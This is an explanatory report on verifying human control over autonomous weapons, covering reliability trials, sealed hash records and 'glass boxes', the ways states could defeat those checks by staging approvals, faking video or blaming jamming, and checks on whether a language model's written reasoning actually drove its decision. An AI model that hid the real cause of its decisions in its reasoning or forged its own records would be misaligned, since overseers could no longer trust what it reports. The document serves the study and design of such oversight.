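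Testers can check a model's written reasoning against its behaviour by using matched scenes that differ in one detail, such as a white flag. If adding the flag makes the model hold fire but its reasoning never mentions the flag, the reasoning has left out the cause of the decision. If the model discusses the flag at length but fires as often as it did without one, the discussion didn't affect the decision. Testers can also delete a sentence from the reasoning, such as one about a school bus, and let the model continue from there. If it reaches the same decision, the deleted sentence probably had little effect.

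### How many trials are enough

A weapon that passes 100 tests may still make a terrible mistake once in every 200 attacks. To claim that a weapon makes a given error less than once in 1,000 attacks, testers need far more trials than most published studies include.

If a weapon's true error rate is 1 in 1,000, its chance of completing *n* independent trials without an error is 0.999<sup>*n*</sup>, which is about 0.05 for 3,000 trials. So if a weapon completes about 3,000 trials without an error, testers can be 95 per cent confident that its error rate is below 1 in 1,000. If it makes one error, they need about 4,700 trials in total. To show with the same confidence that the error rate is below 1 in 10,000, they need about 30,000 trials without an error.

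A quick approximation is to divide three by the number of clean trials. A model that made no legal errors in any of the 136 scenarios used by Li and colleagues could still have an error rate of about 2 per cent. The shortcut doesn't work for very small samples, but under the full calculation, a model with a perfect score on the five scenarios in *Synthesizing the Kill Chain* could still have an error rate of up to 45 per cent.

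The trials also have to be independent. A drone that films one truck for five minutes at ten frames a second collects 3,000 pictures, but if mud on the lens causes an error, the same error may appear in all 3,000. For this calculation, they count as close to one trial.

The result applies only to conditions like those in the tests. Four kinds of terrain, by day and by night, in summer and in winter, make 16 combinations, and running 3,000 trials for each would take 48,000 trials. Spreading 3,000 trials evenly over all 16 would give each combination about 188, enough to rule out only an error rate above about 1.6 per cent. A weapon could then have a good overall record and still fail badly in snow at night.

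*Military AI Needs Technically-Informed Regulation to Safeguard AI Research and its Applications* (Simmons-Edler, Lushenko and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a weapon trained on images from many climates but tested only in temperate parts of Europe. It may perform badly in the tropics even though its training included them. The risk grows if engineers keep adjusting the software until it passes the European tests, because the adjustments can improve its results there while making them worse everywhere else.

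An enemy makes this harder, because enemies look for the conditions in which a weapon fails and then create them. If a certain pattern of paint makes the software mistake a bus for a missile launcher, the error rate from last year's trials is little help in predicting errors in a town where somebody has started painting buses that way. Software updates cause a similar problem. After a significant update, testers can easily rerun all the old scenes on a computer, but they also need new ones, because engineers may have tuned the update on the old ones.

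Cools and Maathuis add that even thorough reliability work cannot guarantee how a weapon will perform, because its parts can interact in unexpected ways. For example, testing the camera, recognition software and radio link separately would not reveal that the software switches to an older target profile whenever the link drops.

Surrender is especially hard to test that many times. No navy can stage 3,000 real surrenders at sea, at night and in different weather, so most of the trials would have to be simulated. Error-free results in those trials would support a claim about real crews only if the simulated sailors and their white sheets gave the drone's software much the same input as real ones would.

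## Checking after an attack who or what decided

Foreign inspectors who want to know whether an army lets its drones choose targets can't run thousands of trials on them, as the army can. They would also learn little from visiting its air bases, because a software change may be enough to make a drone that waits for a pilot's order attack by itself.

### Why inspection in advance fails

Suppose inspectors examine a drone with a camera, a missile and a radio link. In *Stepping back from the brink*, the political scientist Frank Sauer (2021) points out that almost any weapon could have autonomous functions, and nobody can tell from the outside how much it depends on a person. The radio link doesn't show whether a person controls the drone. In *Can an autonomous weapons ban be verified?*, the arms control researcher Mark Gubrud (2014) notes that a weapon with neither a cockpit nor a link probably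 operates alone, but one with both may also be able to.

The inspectors could ask to read the software, but code is hard to interpret even when it is well documented, and an army could obscure it on purpose. The National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence, which advised the US government, considered such inspections in 2021 in *Autonomous Weapon Systems and Risks Associated with AI-Enabled Warfare*. It concluded that inspectors would need access to weapon code at short notice, and that states would probably refuse because disclosure would make their weapons less secure. The commission therefore called arms control of AI-enabled weapons "currently technically unverifiable".

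In *Verification Is Possible*, the German physicist Jürgen Altmann (2024) argues that even a successful inspection would prove little. If inspectors found that a drone needed an order for every attack, technicians could load a different version of the software soon after the inspectors left. A ban on all armed drones would be easier to check, because bomb bays and mounting points for weapons are visible. But Altmann counts about 40 countries that already own armed drones, and he doesn't expect those countries to give them up soon.

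Nuclear inspectors could sometimes rely on physical measurements. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) describes equipment that told two types of missile apart by the neutrons they gave off, and finds no comparable method for AI. A drone that needs permission to fire gives off nothing that distinguishes it from one that doesn't.

Watching for preparations may still help. Gubrud and Altmann (2013), in *Compliance Measures for an Autonomous Weapons Convention*, expected powerful autonomous weapons to need extensive trials, which are hard to hide. Their argument is more convincing for a swarm that hunts tanks than for a simple weapon, since hobbyists have built autonomous paintball guns at home, as Kallenborn points out.

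### What outsiders can learn from the battlefield

Kallenborn would instead look for evidence during and after combat. One sign is how fast the drone reacts. If it turns towards a truck a tenth of a second after the truck leaves a tunnel, no person could have reacted that quickly. But a pilot may have marked the truck before it entered the tunnel. An outsider also needs to know when the drone's camera first picked up the truck, which a video filmed from the ground seldom shows. A slow reaction is not evidence of human control, because a programmer can add a delay.

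Large numbers of drones also raise suspicion, since one person can steer only a few at a time. Suppose 300 drones attack a base and each needs 30 seconds of an operator's attention. Fifteen operators could handle them if the attacks were spread evenly over ten minutes, but it would take 150 if they all came within one minute. Kallenborn warns that even then, the drones may be following satellite-navigation routes that people programmed beforehand. He considers it stronger evidence of autonomy if a large group changes its behaviour when something unexpected happens.

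Wreckage can provide firmer evidence. If a drone had no means of receiving commands, nobody could have steered it or called it back after launch. But a person may have chosen the target beforehand, for example by loading the coordinates of a fuel depot. Investigators must also look for more than a radio, since some drones in Ukraine take commands through a long fibre-optic cable. If they find a receiver, they know only that somebody could have sent a command.

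Finding an AI chip in a drone is inconclusive, since piloted drones may carry one too, but Kallenborn regards the absence of a chip as strong evidence that the drone could not act autonomously. That inference is too strong for simple weapons. The Harpy only compares radar signals with a stored set, and engineers designed it long before specialised AI chips became common. The paintball guns also weaken his argument. A missing chip is better evidence against advanced image recognition than against autonomy in general.

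A recovered drone may also contain flight logs, pictures and video. Investigators could learn much more from these than from the drone's parts, but military drones may encrypt their data or destroy themselves, and investigators seldom have a clean copy of the software for comparison. *Drone Forensics*, from the NATO-linked air power centre JAPCC, adds that home-built and heavily modified drones are a growing problem for investigators.

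Logs can also be false. *A Survey of Security Challenges and Solutions for UAS Traffic Management (UTM)* (2026) warns that attackers can alter unsecured drone logs or feed in invented flight data. In war, the side that was attacked often recovers the wreck, and it may want to accuse its enemy of using an autonomous weapon. The owner can then reply that the accuser planted the evidence.

Public evidence established that the Kargu-2 drone in Libya could attack autonomously, but not whether it had. A state that truthfully says a pilot ordered an attack will also find very little in the wreckage to prove it.

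### Sealed records and glass boxes

Gubrud and Altmann's proposal addresses that problem by requiring the state to be able to prove, for each attack, that a responsible person ordered it. Treaty inspectors would not try to prove that a weapon lacks an autonomous mode. An operator would have to approve the attack, not merely fail to object to it. The proposal would exempt some defences against missiles and shells, but even those would have to wait for a human decision for as long as safety allowed.

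The proof depends on a hash function, a procedure that turns a file of any length into a short code. The same file always produces the same code, but changing a single bit produces a different one, and nobody can work back from the code to the file. With SHA-256, a common hash function, making an altered video with the same code as the original would take about 2<sup>256</sup> attempts, or roughly 1 followed by 77 zeros. The code therefore works as a digital fingerprint, and a record becomes a sealed record once its fingerprint is stored where the record's owner can't change it.

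Under the scheme, a "black box" at the operator's console stores:

- the video and other data on the operator's screen;
- a camera view of the console and the operator's hands;
- the commands the console receives and sends, from just before the target's selection until shortly after the order to attack;
- the identities of the operator and the responsible commander, perhaps encoded in physical keys that the weapon needs in order to work.

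A second black box on the weapon stores the moment of firing and the weapon's own data. The state keeps both records.

Each black box has a "glass box" beside it, so called because its hardware and software are open for anyone to examine. The glass box stores only the record's fingerprint and a time stamp, which Gubrud and Altmann together call a "use of force identifier". The console's glass box also sends its identifier to the weapon's glass box, to show that the console and the weapon were in contact.

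Here is how this might work for an attack on a truck, with invented times and shortened fingerprints:

| Time | What happens |
|---|---|
| 14:03:10.0 | Live video of the truck appears on the operator's screen |
| 14:03:31.0 | The operator selects the truck |
| 14:03:42.0 | The operator orders the attack |
| 14:03:43.1 | The drone fires, and its glass box stores the time and the fingerprint B20A |
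| 14:03:45.0 | The console's record ends, and its glass box stores the fingerprint 7C1E with the time of the order, 14:03:42.0 |
| 14:03:45.4 | The drone's glass box receives and stores a copy of 7C1E and the time of the order |

Inspectors from a treaty organisation visit the base a few weeks later. They download the identifiers and check that the glass boxes are working, but they don't see the video. Altmann suggests that a secure connection to a national server could replace some of these visits.

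Eight months later, the organisation picks this attack at random or because someone complained. By then the video is of little use to an enemy, so the state hands over the two records. The inspectors run them through the same hash function and get 7C1E and B20A. They also confirm that the order came 1.1 seconds before the shot.

Now suppose the original video showed two children beside the truck, and an officer cut the three seconds in which they were visible. The shortened file produces the fingerprint 19F4. The officer can't fix this by changing the code in the console's glass box, because the drone and the treaty organisation both have copies of 7C1E. The inspectors can't learn from the mismatch what the officer removed. A damaged disk could also cause a mismatch, so the state would need good backups to avoid false suspicion.

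The time stamps also help expose an order staged after the shot. If the drone had fired by itself at 14:03:43.1 and staff had staged an order at 14:05, the order's time stamp would be later than the shot's. This check requires the clocks to agree to well within a second. An ordinary quartz clock can drift by about a second a day, so if a drone were cut off from satellite time for several days, a genuine order could appear to have come after the shot.

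### Ways to defeat the scheme

A state could stage the approval before the shot. The software chooses the truck and sends the console a warning that it will fire in two seconds, and a clerk presses the button. The recording would then show real hands giving the order before the shot, and both fingerprints would match. With more effort, the state could feed the recorder an artificial video of an operator at work. The hash would not expose the fake, because it only reveals changes made after the recorder has sealed the file.

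Gubrud and Altmann admit that it is difficult to prove that a particular person gave a command. They propose to make forgery hard with the camera, the personal keys and regular inspection of the equipment. Altmann wrote in 2024 that researchers still needed to study cheating and countermeasures systematically.

*Hardware-rooted attestation for AI-agent evidence* (2026) explains the difficulty by comparing an aircraft's flight recorder with the crew's logbook. People trust the flight recorder because somebody other than the crew builds it, seals it and controls who opens it. A log that an operator's own system writes is closer to the logbook, even if nobody can alter it later. Glass boxes are partly like flight recorders because outsiders can inspect them, but the video they fingerprint still comes from a console that belongs to the army under suspicion.

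An army might also leave an attack out of the records. Gubrud and Altmann would require states to register every remotely operated weapon. If a registered drone fired without an order, its glass box would record a shot with no matching identifier from a console. To reveal whether anyone had deleted that entry, each new entry could include the fingerprint of the one before. *Agent Flight Recorder* (2026) also notes that this method, called a hash chain, protects entries made before an intruder takes over the recorder, but not those made afterwards.

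An unregistered drone would leave no entries, but witnesses, online videos or wreckage can still establish that an attack took place. The treaty organisation can then ask for the record of the attack. Altmann would treat it as a reason to ask if the drones reacted very fast, or if there were more independent groups of them than a plausible number of operators could control.

Random checks would also catch some gaps and false records, provided inspectors could recognise them. If a state reports 1,000 attacks and ten of the records are defective, a random check of 50 records has about a 40 per cent chance of including at least one of the ten. Checking 200 raises this to about 89 per cent.

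Jamming creates a harder problem. If a jammer cuts the link just after the drone in the example fires, the copy of 7C1E never arrives, and an honest attack looks much like one in which the drone had no contact with its operator. If inspectors accept jamming as an excuse, cheats will use it too, but if they reject it, the enemy can make lawful attacks look unlawful by jamming the link.

A better design might attach a signed code to the order itself and keep the weapon locked until the code arrives, so that it could not fire without one. This would also deal with a weakness in the original design, in which the identifier reaches the weapon after it has fired. An identifier that arrives then can show that the link was working by that time, but not that the order caused the shot. The drawback is that a jammer could stop any attack whose order had not yet got through, and armies want autonomy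 partly because it resists jamming.

A one-way drone destroys its own glass box, so Altmann proposes that it send its data to the control station just before the attack and that the station calculate both fingerprints. The data must get through during the last seconds of the flight, when jamming is most common. Both records also end up in one place, so an army that falsifies the console record no longer has to make it match the record in a separate device on the weapon.

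Altmann says the rules for such weapons still need work. Expendable drones, which might have seemed a special case in 2013, are now so common in Ukraine that they make up much of what a treaty would have to cover. His estimate that the extra equipment would add negligible cost is more convincing for a large reusable aircraft than for a drone worth a few hundred dollars.

The scheme handles the objection about secrecy best. The treaty organisation holds no video until months after the attack, and Gubrud and Altmann say that anyone who stole its collection would get only "strings of gibberish". That is true of the fingerprints, but each has a time stamp, so a thief could learn when and how often a country had attacked. The boxes would have to encrypt the time stamps to prevent this.

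A state might also be willing to disclose its operator's commands but not a video that reveals how good its cameras are. A Merkle tree, one of the established methods that *Agent Flight Recorder* lists, would let inspectors check the commands without seeing the video. With a single fingerprint of the whole record, they would need the complete file. To build the tree, the recorder fingerprints each piece of the record separately, then combines the fingerprints in pairs until one is left. For a record of 1,024 pieces, the state could hand over one piece and ten intermediate fingerprints, and inspectors could confirm that the piece belonged to the sealed record. Inspectors would have to choose the pieces themselves, because otherwise the state could withhold the three seconds with the children.

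These answers meet only part of NSCAI's objection. The commission reasoned that states have no feasible way to show each other whether a weapon is autonomous or what it can do. Sealed records don't change that. A state could comply for years while keeping autonomous software in reserve, then install it and expel the inspectors when a major war began. CNAS's *Artificial Intelligence and Arms Control* notes that past rules allowing a weapon in some circumstances but not others broke down in wartime.

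But a rule that a person must order each attack differs from a ban on owning a capability, and compliance with it can be at least partly checked. NSCAI itself recommended research into ways to reassure other countries about a weapon without revealing sensitive details. Sealed records have not yet been proven to work in combat. In 2024, Altmann was still calling for simulations, followed by hardware tests with government cooperation.

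### Signed records and checks before firing

Newer proposals add digital signatures. A device signs each entry with a secret key, and anyone with the matching public key can check the signature. A valid signature shows that the entry came from that device or from somebody else who had its secret key.

*Hardware-rooted attestation for AI-agent evidence* also proposes that a protected component, which the operator did not design, confirm the identity of the system writing the log. Applied to weapons, the same technique could report a signed fingerprint of the software that was running. If technicians changed the software after an inspection, the fingerprint would change too. Inspectors would still need to know what the approved version does, and a government may not trust a security chip made by a rival.

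Blycha, Myint and colleagues go further in *Law at the Speed of AI* (2026) with their Autonomy Under Law Architecture, designed for AI systems in business and government as well as defence. A register links each system to a responsible person or organisation. Officers write a mission plan both in ordinary language and as rules that a computer can apply. Before the system acts, a component called a legal interlock checks the proposed act against those rules, then allows it, refuses it or refers it to a named officer. The interlock records the result, the version of the rules and a digital fingerprint of the information it used.

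The proposal resembles Devitt's advance control directive, but adds a lock and a recorder. If the drone loses contact, the interlock keeps applying the rules loaded before launch, and permission lapses when the drone reaches its time or area limit. For some kinds of attack, the system could use force only if the interlocks of several officers all allowed it.

A glass box helps inspectors discover an unauthorised attack months later, whereas an interlock is supposed to prevent it. But *Law at the Speed of AI* uses an unarmed search-and-rescue drone as its worked example, and Blycha and colleagues leave lethal autonomous weapons to a later paper. They also list an interlock that forges or suppresses its own records among the threats they have yet to analyse, so their system, too, depends on who builds and controls the recorder. Simulations comparing harm with and without the architecture are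 under way, but the team has not published the results.

### What a perfect record would still leave out

If nobody cheats and every fingerprint matches, the record of the attack on the truck shows what was on the screen, that it was there for 32 seconds before the order, and that an operator gave the order. The record would be the same whether the operator spent those seconds looking for people near the truck and asking whether it was really military, or thinking about the end of the shift.

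The record is better at ruling out deliberation than at confirming it. It can rule it out when the order came too quickly, but also when the operator lacked the necessary information. If the children were outside the frame, even a conscientious operator could not have taken them into account from that picture. Investigators could also ask why the operator never opened an available second camera view.

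The content of the display matters as much as how long it was on the screen. A display might show live video, or only a red square with the words "military truck, 94 per cent". *The End of Human Judgment in the Kill Chain?* (2026) warns that a person's presence can become ineffectual once AI has taken over work such as intelligence analysis. Gubrud and Altmann require the commander to have enough information to tell combatants from civilians without relying on the machine's assessment, and to hold fire otherwise. A sealed record could show whether the army had supplied that information, but not whether the commander used it.

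Gubrud and Altmann's scheme also records attacks but not refusals, which makes careless approval harder to detect. An operator with 40 recorded attacks may have approved all 40 proposals or 40 of 400. To tell which, investigators would need a record of every target the software proposed, including those the operator rejected. They could then check whether the operator took longer over doubtful targets and rejected them more often, and compare this with results from planted errors.

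Blycha and colleagues acknowledge the same limit in their own system. If an officer approves an act without evaluating it, the interlock records the approval under that officer's name but does not prevent it. They compare this to how the law treats anyone who signs a document. The comparison is reasonable for assigning responsibility, but a signature doesn't show that the signatory read the document.

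A record could reveal more about an autonomous weapon's decision than about a person's. Investigators can rerun software if they have its sensor data, exact version and settings, but they can't put a human operator back into the same state of mind. They could add a white flag to the recorded scene, or remove one, and see whether the drone would still have fired. This would apply the matched-scene test to the attack in dispute. States would probably refuse to hand over the software, for the reasons NSCAI gave, but they might agree to rerun it on their own computers while inspectors supervise.

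If the weapon used a language model, the record might also contain the model's written reasoning. A matching fingerprint would prove that nobody had edited the text since the attack. To find out whether the reasoning affected the decision, investigators would still have to rerun the model with parts of the text changed or removed.

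## Who reviews these decisions, and under what rules

Tests and records are useful only if someone has the authority to demand them and act on the results. A drone built to attack military trucks could go through five reviews: three before it reaches a combat unit, one before a mission and one after something goes wrong.

| Review | Who carries it out | What they have to go on | What they can stop |
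|---|---|---|---|
| Weapons review | Government lawyers | The design, the intended use and test results | Purchase or use, if the ministry follows their advice |
| Senior approval (United States) | Three top Pentagon officials | The military service's case for the drone | Development, and later fielding |
| Purchase certification | Procurement officials and testers | The contract and the trial results | Acceptance of the drone |
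| Authorisation of a mission | The commander, often with a legal adviser | Intelligence, maps and the drone's known weaknesses | The mission |
| Investigation | Usually the military itself | Logs, video, wreckage and witnesses | Future use of the drone |

All these people could ask how long and how well somebody weighs an attack, but the main rules they work under don't require them to.

### The lawyers' review

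A weapons review is a state's legal examination of a new weapon before fielding it. Article 36 of Additional Protocol I requires member states to determine whether the law would forbid using the weapon in some or all circumstances. The United States has not joined that treaty but reviews its weapons under its own policy. Each state conducts its own reviews and does not have to publish the results.

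The lawyers judge a type of weapon in its expected use, so they can examine only whether an operator will have a chance to think. They could ask how many seconds the operator gets, whether the screen shows people near the truck, and how many planted errors operators caught in trials. They could then approve the drone on condition that operators always get 30 seconds and live video. But Article 36 does not list these questions, and a lawyer could complete a review without asking any of them.

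Software updates can also make a review out of date. Suppose the review takes 12 weeks and the manufacturer updates the drone's recognition software every two weeks. By the time the lawyers sign, the software is six versions ahead of the one they examined. A June 2026 draft from the Geneva talks called for a further review when a state changed how a weapon identifies, selects or engages targets. Negotiators dropped that provision in September, according to Hankyoreh 21's *‘인간 통제’ 문턱 낮아진 AI 무기, 재앙 되나* (2026), a South Korean magazine article that compares the two texts.

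Networked weapons make it hard to know what to review. Aurel Sari points out on EJIL: Talk! that the new Geneva definition could cover equipment that merely might feed data to an autonomous weapon. States might then have to review sensors and software that are not weapons, and Sari finds it unclear whether the negotiators intended this. Reviewing every military weather station would be excessive, but a review limited to the drone would miss a trained filter that selects which radar contacts reach the weapon, and that filter can affect who dies as much as the warhead does.

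Other countries would see little of this work. Turkey, which has not joined Additional Protocol I either, recorded two reservations in September, according to the United Nations transcript: each state would conduct legal reviews according to its own obligations, and nobody would have to share source code or training data.

### "Appropriate levels of human judgment"

In the United States, the drone may also need approval under Directive 3000.09, the Pentagon's policy on autonomy in weapons. Under the January 2023 version, three senior officials must approve it before formal development starts, and three must approve it again before fielding. The policy chief and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff take part in both decisions. The research chief joins them for the first and the acquisition chief for the second.

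Reviewers consider, among other things, whether trained operators can understand the controls. They also check that the drone will finish its attacks within the time and area its commander intended, or else stop or ask for further instructions. This requirement limits how long the drone may operate but does not guarantee the operator any time to think.

The directive's central requirement is that a weapon's design let the people who command and operate it apply "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". It doesn't define "appropriate" by a minimum decision time or a maximum error rate. Officials could approve one truck drone that gives its operator a minute to decide and another that gives two seconds, and defend both decisions. The requirement also concerns what the design allows, so a drone could meet it even if its operators approved every target without looking.

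In a 2018 paper for the Geneva talks, the American government explained why it preferred a flexible standard. It argued that the right level of judgement varies with the weapon, the type of warfare and the setting, and even between functions of the same weapon. A computer may perform some of those functions better than a person. On this view, people can exercise judgement by deciding how, when, where and why to use a weapon, without controlling it by hand.

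This is a good argument against requiring the same amount of time for every weapon, but not against officials setting an amount for each weapon when they approve it and later checking whether operators get that much.

Many weapons don't need approval from the three officials. The directive exempts semi-autonomous weapons, which attack only targets that an operator has selected, and supervised systems that defend crewed ships and bases against sudden attack. The deputy secretary can also waive senior approval when the military need is urgent. Whether a drone that can work with or without its operator needs approval therefore depends largely on how the Pentagon classifies it. In *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul*, Tan (2026) argues that the push to put AI into weapons has exposed disagreement over what "autonomous weapons" means, and that the existing definitions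 need an update.

Congress has used earlier defence acts mainly to obtain information. The act for 2024 requires the Pentagon to notify Congress within 30 days of changing the directive, and the act for 2025 requires regular reports on the approval and deployment of lethal autonomous weapons. Neither provision sets a minimum decision time, such as the five seconds ARI has proposed.

### Limits written into a contract

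A military can make a vague standard precise when it buys a weapon. The Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI) told delegates in March that during procurement, states specify how people and machines will interact and carry out legal reviews and assurance checks, according to the UN disarmament office's meeting page (UNODA, 2026). A contract for the truck drone could require that operators, given 20 seconds to decide, reject at least 90 of 100 planted errors and accept at least 90 of 100 correct recommendations. If the operators failed, the military could refuse delivery.

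Contracts can also discourage manufacturers from giving operators more time to decide. If a buyer asks for no more than ten seconds between detection and attack, a manufacturer that adds a longer pause for the operator will lose the sale.

In January 2026, Pete Hegseth, the Secretary of War, issued an AI strategy in which he wrote that the risks of moving too slowly outweighed those of imperfect alignment. The strategy created a body that could waive internal requirements not set by law. It also gave officials 180 days to add "any lawful use" language to contracts for AI services, which would stop suppliers from forbidding uses that the law allows.

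This led to a dispute with Anthropic, whose Claude models the military was already using. Anthropic refused to let the Pentagon use them for mass surveillance of Americans or in fully autonomous weapons. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote on 26 February that such weapons might be critical to national defence, but that the best current models were not reliable enough to run them. The Pentagon replied that it had no interest in either use but would not let a company decide which lawful operations it could carry out.

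When Anthropic held to its limits, President Trump ordered federal agencies to stop using its products, and Hegseth declared the company a supply-chain risk. Anthropic sued. A federal judge in California temporarily blocked the measures in March, but in April an appeals court in Washington refused to suspend a separate designation while it considered the case.

OpenAI reached its own agreement with the Pentagon at the height of the dispute. The published terms bar the military from using OpenAI's models to direct autonomous weapons independently wherever law, regulation or Pentagon policy requires human control. But the main Pentagon policy, Directive 3000.09, requires "appropriate" judgement and lets officials decide what that means. The clause therefore adds little to the Pentagon's existing rules.

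The Pentagon reasonably objects to private companies making military policy, since voters can't remove a company's executives. Anthropic replies, also reasonably, that a manufacturer often knows better than its customer where a product fails. Neither position does much to prevent hurried approval. If Claude recommended a truck as a target and an operator approved the attack half a second later, Anthropic's ban would not cover the attack, because the weapon would not be fully autonomous.

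### The commander and the investigators

The commander's authorisation is the first review in which somebody considers a specific place and time. The commander can refuse the mission, shorten it or choose another weapon. But the signed form may not show whether the commander spent 30 seconds or an hour on the decision. A written justification such as Devitt's advance control directive would at least give a later investigator something to check.

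Investigators are the only reviewers who can examine a decision after someone has made it. They can question the operator and, if the records survive, compare the time of an alert with the time of the approval and find out what was on the screen. They usually belong to the military that carried out the attack, and they tend to start work because someone has reported harm, so an operator who approves 200 targets without thinking may never be investigated if every approval happens to be right.

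In the worst recent case, a Tomahawk missile, which is not an autonomous weapon, destroyed an elementary school in the Iranian town of Minab on 28 February 2026, the first day of the American and Israeli strikes on Iran. Iranian authorities counted 168 dead, more than 110 of them children. *What 80 Years of Arms Control Teaches Us About Military AI* (Wan, Tefera and colleagues) cites a *Military Times* investigation that found that the likely cause was a targeting failure. The Maven software had processed old data that still classified the site as a military compound, although it had been a school for more than a decade.

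Wan and colleagues blame the speed of the process and the people who deferred to the software. But the same file could also have misled an analyst who had an hour to study it and did not look for newer pictures.

None of the first three reviews would have caught this error if applied to the missile, because the error was in the data used to produce the missile's coordinates. Reviewers of Maven could have asked how old a record may be before somebody must recheck it. Sari's broad reading of the Geneva definition would not necessarily have required a review of Maven, because a Tomahawk sent to fixed coordinates does not select its own target.

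### What the Geneva report kept and what it lost

No international body takes part in these reviews. The closest thing to a common standard is a report that 128 countries agreed on in Geneva in September (AFP, *UN agrees text on lethal autonomous weapons*, Arab News, 2026). It lists elements for a possible future instrument and creates no new legal obligations.

The group's chair, Robert in den Bosch of the Netherlands, summarised the report a week later, according to the transcript of the United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*. The report requires "control and human judgement" to ensure that attacks comply with the law, and specifies how people are to exercise both. People must be able to understand how a weapon will be used and what effects to expect in different circumstances. The report also includes measures to reduce risks throughout a weapon's life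 and to keep people responsible.

Earlier drafts were more specific. In a statement during the last week, Human Rights Watch's *Convention on Conventional Weapons Group of Governmental Experts* (2026), the campaigners listed four parts of the paragraph on human control that they wanted to keep:

- a responsible chain of command, so that a person can assess whether an attack would be lawful;
- limits on matters such as the type of target, the time, the area and the number of engagements;
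- an assurance that only a person can change the weapon's targets or mission;
- the ability to deactivate the weapon.

Hankyoreh 21 found that the final report omits both the limit on engagements and the rule about changing targets. Negotiators also removed a ban on using weapons whose effects people cannot anticipate and limit as the law requires, and a provision against making or acquiring weapons that cannot be used lawfully. Human Rights Watch's *UN talks on killer robots ends with calls for negotiations growing* (2026) reports that the final version no longer mentions design and development or ethical considerations.

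The drafts called for autonomous weapons to be predictable, reliable, traceable and explainable, but none of these terms is in the final report. The omission of "traceability" matters most for checking decisions. A University of Nottingham representative had defined it for the delegates as recording and preserving a weapon's inputs, outputs and behaviour so that somebody could reconstruct them.

Russia, India and Israel objected that terms such as "traceable" and "explainable" were unclear. Turkey said that absolute predictability was not a realistic standard for systems that learn, and Pakistan replied that nobody was asking for it. Turkey's point about prediction is fair, but it has little to do with recording. A military can store the pictures and match scores from a drone whose behaviour it can't fully predict, and those records are more useful when the drone is less predictable.

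Even the drafts would not have required much evidence about the operator. The Nottingham definition covers the weapon's behaviour, so a military could have met it with a perfect log of the drone and no record of what its operator looked at. The GGE on LAWS draft of December 2025 did not require a minimum decision time or a record of decisions. The chair's summary and the critics' accounts of the final report don't mention a minimum time either, and the negotiators dropped traceability, which was the closest thing to a duty to keep records.

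The removal of the ban on unpredictable effects may matter less in law. The United States said the ban repeated another provision, which requires any use of these weapons to comply with the law. Israel said the law requires a reasonable assessment of expected harm based on the information available, not foreknowledge of the weapon's effects. Austria couldn't understand the objections, because the ban had long been in the draft without complaint and reflected existing duties. In a working paper for the session, the ICRC (2026) had also connected it to the existing ban on indiscriminate attacks. If Austria and the ICRC are right, states still have the duty, but weapons reviewers no longer have a clear question to ask about it.

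Negotiators also changed "human judgement and control" to "control and human judgement". Portugal and Pakistan feared that the new order could let a machine exercise the control. Greece preferred the old order but accepted the new one because the text made clear that people exercise the control, according to a United Nations transcript. Pakistan had earlier explained why both words are needed. Judgement means deciding, for example, whether a target is lawful and whether the expected harm is excessive, while control means being able to act on that decision by starting, stopping or changing the attack. For example, an operator who realises that the truck is a bus but cannot recall the drone has judgement but no control.

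Much of the cutting came at the end. According to the United Nations transcript, on Thursday 3 September the chair circulated a draft that kept the disputed terms and added explanations. He had already removed the provision on making and acquiring weapons. Some delegations thought "shall" sounded like a treaty, and he feared that "should" would weaken existing duties. Switzerland called the draft a minimum basis for further work and urged delegations not to dilute it further, but they adopted a weaker version the following night.

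### Two more years of talks

SIPRI (2025) called the end of 2026 a critical juncture, when governments would have to decide whether to extend, adapt or replace the existing talks. The Review Conference of the weapons convention, which met in Geneva from 16 to 21 November, gave governments two more years to develop an instrument but did not decide whether the instrument would be legally binding.

A clear majority had wanted more. Halfway through the week, Stop Killer Robots counted 98 states that supported binding rules (*98 States support a legally binding instrument on autonomous weapons*). In September, Human Rights Watch had counted 76 states in favour of starting negotiations, 70 of them with a vote in the convention.

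But the convention works by consensus, so a single state can block a decision. If each of 128 states independently had a 1 per cent chance of objecting, the chance that none objected would be about 28 per cent.

*Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons* (Løvold, 2026) describes how the majority's proposal was weakened. Løvold clearly favours a treaty, but he records the wording in detail. The week began with a proposal to negotiate a binding protocol by 2028, and a dozen states supported a one-year deadline. By Friday, the proposal had become a "framework protocol", a term hardly anyone in the room seemed to understand. At about two on Saturday morning, delegates were considering a plan to "negotiate" an instrument that would include "prohibitions and restrictions". Russia reportedly objected to both phrases. By half past three, "negotiate" had become "elaborate" and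 the reference to prohibitions and restrictions was gone.

In September, Russia had said that existing law already applies in full to these weapons and that it saw no convincing argument for new restrictions. It called human control important but wanted each state to choose its form. The United States also argues that existing law is enough, according to a Reuters report carried by ThePrint. Løvold blames both countries for weakening the November text, though he says it was Russia that refused the word "negotiate".

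European governments took different positions. At the September preparatory meeting, Austria called for a mandate to negotiate a protocol and said that another round of discussion would not settle the remaining disputes. Britain wanted a new mandate that could command broad support and keep the work within the convention. France had been willing to accept the fuller draft of 3 September as a basis for later work, but stressed that the draft was not a treaty.

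The November decision changes nothing yet for an operator with ten seconds to approve a target. National rules remain in force. The new instrument could still require records or a minimum decision time, but only if the governments that removed traceability in September agree.

### How often treaties come with oversight

A binding treaty might not provide for inspectors. Wan and colleagues examined 128 arms control agreements from 1817 to 2021 and sorted them into four levels of oversight. At the first level, an independent body checks what states do; at the second, states report on themselves and nobody checks; at the third, they can only raise concerns with each other; and at the fourth, there is no oversight. Nearly 40 per cent of the agreements, or about 50, fall into the fourth level, more than into any other.

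There were 17 new agreements with independent verification in the 1990s and none in the 2000s. New START, which limited American and Russian nuclear weapons, was one of only two from the 2010s. It expired in February 2026, and nothing has replaced it.

These figures come from a two-day research event and count every agreement equally, whether it covers a few warships or thousands of nuclear warheads. They show how often governments leave out oversight, but not how often the agreements fail as a result. The data begin in 1817, when Britain and the United States agreed to limit their warships on the Great Lakes. That agreement has no inspectors and is still in force. However, each side could see the other's ships, whereas looking at a drone doesn't show whether it is set to wait for its operator.

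Wan and colleagues recommend leaving the convention and copying the Oslo Process, which produced the treaty against cluster munitions. In 2007, a group of states frustrated by the consensus rule agreed on a goal and a two-year deadline. They allowed voting, so no single state could block the outcome, and included civil society groups. By the team's count, 111 states signed. The United States, Russia and China did not, and both Russia and Ukraine have since used cluster munitions.

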